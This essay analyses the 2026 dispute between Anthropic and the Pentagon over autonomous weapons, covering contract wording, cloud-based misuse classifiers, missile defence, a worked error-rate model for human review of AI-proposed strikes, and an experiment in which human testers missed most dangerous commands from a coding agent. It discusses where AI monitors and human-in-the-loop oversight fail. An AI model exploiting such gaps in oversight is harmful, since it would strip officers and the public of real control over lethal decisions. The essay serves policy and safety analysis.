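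OpenAI's clause is harder to apply when nobody approves the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control, and lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. Once they approve one, the clause may no longer prohibit anything. OpenAI says its contract locks in the policies of early 2026 even if the Pentagon later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from Supreme Court precedent and a standard contracts treatise that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The clause's wording gives them some support, since the sentence on testing cites the directive by date but the sentence on human control cites no date. The question matters in practice because the directive is due for an update.

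OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone out of radio contact, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a data centre. OpenAI can also monitor for misuse with its own classifiers and security-cleared staff, whereas Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its limits technically. But in a leaked memo, described in RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, Amodei argued that a model can't reliably detect whether a human is in the loop. A classifier might recognise a request for a ranked list of targets but not whether the officer reads the list.

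### The missile question

Missile defence was the most awkward case for Anthropic. In early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Anthropic's models could help stop. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, the arrangement was impractical, because there would be little time to call during a missile attack.

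Anthropic's two wordings also differ in what they cover. An interceptor that chooses which missiles to hit, with no person involved, is a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition, but it may not count as "lethal autonomous warfare" because its targets are machines. Amodei tried to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, as the 2015 open letter had, but Michael replied that "there is no distinction in our world" between them. His department's directive does distinguish them, however, by exempting some supervised defensive systems from senior review. Still, the Patriot shootdowns lend some support to Michael's view.

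Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted what Anthropic feared, writing that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. But in an interview with Pirate Wires, Michael did not deny wanting autonomous weapons, and brought up Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The two positions are consistent if switching a weapon on counts as human involvement. In 2013, Article 36 had found the same gap between a British minister's promise of human control and his ministry's doctrine.

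### Testing the reliability argument

Amodei's main technical claim was that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described a "basic unpredictability" in them that nobody had solved. The claim applies only to weapons powered by this kind of AI. Yudilevich, in a Times of Israel blog, quotes Michael Horowitz as saying that the US military has used autonomous weapons for more than 40 years, and adds that those older systems went through Pentagon testing.

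Claude plausibly wasn't ready, but Amodei's statement gives no error rate and describes no test. According to Judge Lin's summary, Anthropic based its view on how it had trained and tested Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Her summary contains no test results either, so outsiders can't tell how far Claude fell short or what improvement would have changed Anthropic's mind.

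A useful test would fix one version of the model and one task, such as picking out military vehicles in drone video of a town. Testers would add decoys, jammed signals and civilian lorries, and count wrong targets for the model alone, for officers alone, and for officers checking the model under different time limits. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, so another team could reproduce a failure. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already evaluate each new version on prompts that imitate real use and compare its answers with people's. Michael's office is responsible for many of the Pentagon's testable requirements for autonomous weapons. He and Amodei could in principle have negotiated an error rate.

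In the earlier example of 500 proposed strikes, such a test might show that removing the officer, who has 20 seconds to review each strike, would let three more wrong strikes through, while giving the officer three minutes would prevent 17. Anthropic's limit rules out removing the officer but doesn't require more time for review.

The same figures can show when better reliability would make the officer unnecessary. The officer with three minutes stops 80 per cent of wrong proposals and 4 per cent of right ones. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, those rejections do more good than harm as long as

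0.8 × 10 × *e* > 0.04 × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the model's error rate. The officer is worth having until *e* falls to about 0.5 per cent, or one proposal in 200. If a wrong strike is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about one in 2,000. The calculation assumes that the officer stays just as alert as errors become rarer, which the research on automation bias gives reason to doubt. It also treats errors as independent. Thousands of drones running the same model could all mistake the same type of bus for a tank on the same day, so a low average rate wouldn't be enough.

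Anthropic's objection is temporary on this argument. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make its systems more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept the offer.

Amodei's other argument doesn't depend on error rates. He told interviewers he worried about a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a more reliable drone army would make their refusal matter less. Even so, he asked for "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", which suggests he would accept such weapons once the guardrails existed. Article 36 went further, since it would object even to a machine that never made a mistake.

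### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon replied that lawful use is for the government to decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argued that those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

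This is a strong argument about who should make military decisions, and Amodei agreed that private companies shouldn't. It is weaker on what a company must sell. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, though she noted Michael's account of the phone calls. A requirement that uses be lawful also restrains the Pentagon less than it might seem to, because much of the detailed control over autonomous weapons comes from a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite.

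Others wanted Congress to set the limits. In response to the dispute, Max Tegmark said that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to "codify" the limits. The Future of Life Institute now quotes his response below its announcement of Heather Roff's grant, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Amodei also argued for guardrails from Congress in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

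A law would bind every supplier, so Anthropic's rivals couldn't win a contract by dropping the limit. It would also answer the complaint about unelected executives. But a law that only required a person in the loop would still allow an officer just 20 seconds to decide. The Senate committee's draft defence bill is better in this respect because it requires records that investigators could use to look for officers who approve everything, though it sets no minimum for how many errors an officer should catch.

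### Proposals and research

It isn't clear that the dispute led any laboratory or agency to fund or publish research on measuring human control in military use. Anthropic's rejected offer was about making models more reliable, not how well officers supervise them. OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would convene a working group with AI companies and cloud providers to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, used his own time to write a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the framework went unevaluated and that Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway.

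Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with its programming agent is the closest thing to the missing research. Human testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The company had spent the spring defending a limit that depends on a human in the loop, and the experiment showed how little that person may catch. Researchers could run the same experiment with officers reviewing ranked targets, but they would need the Pentagon's help because Anthropic can't see the military's prompts to Claude.
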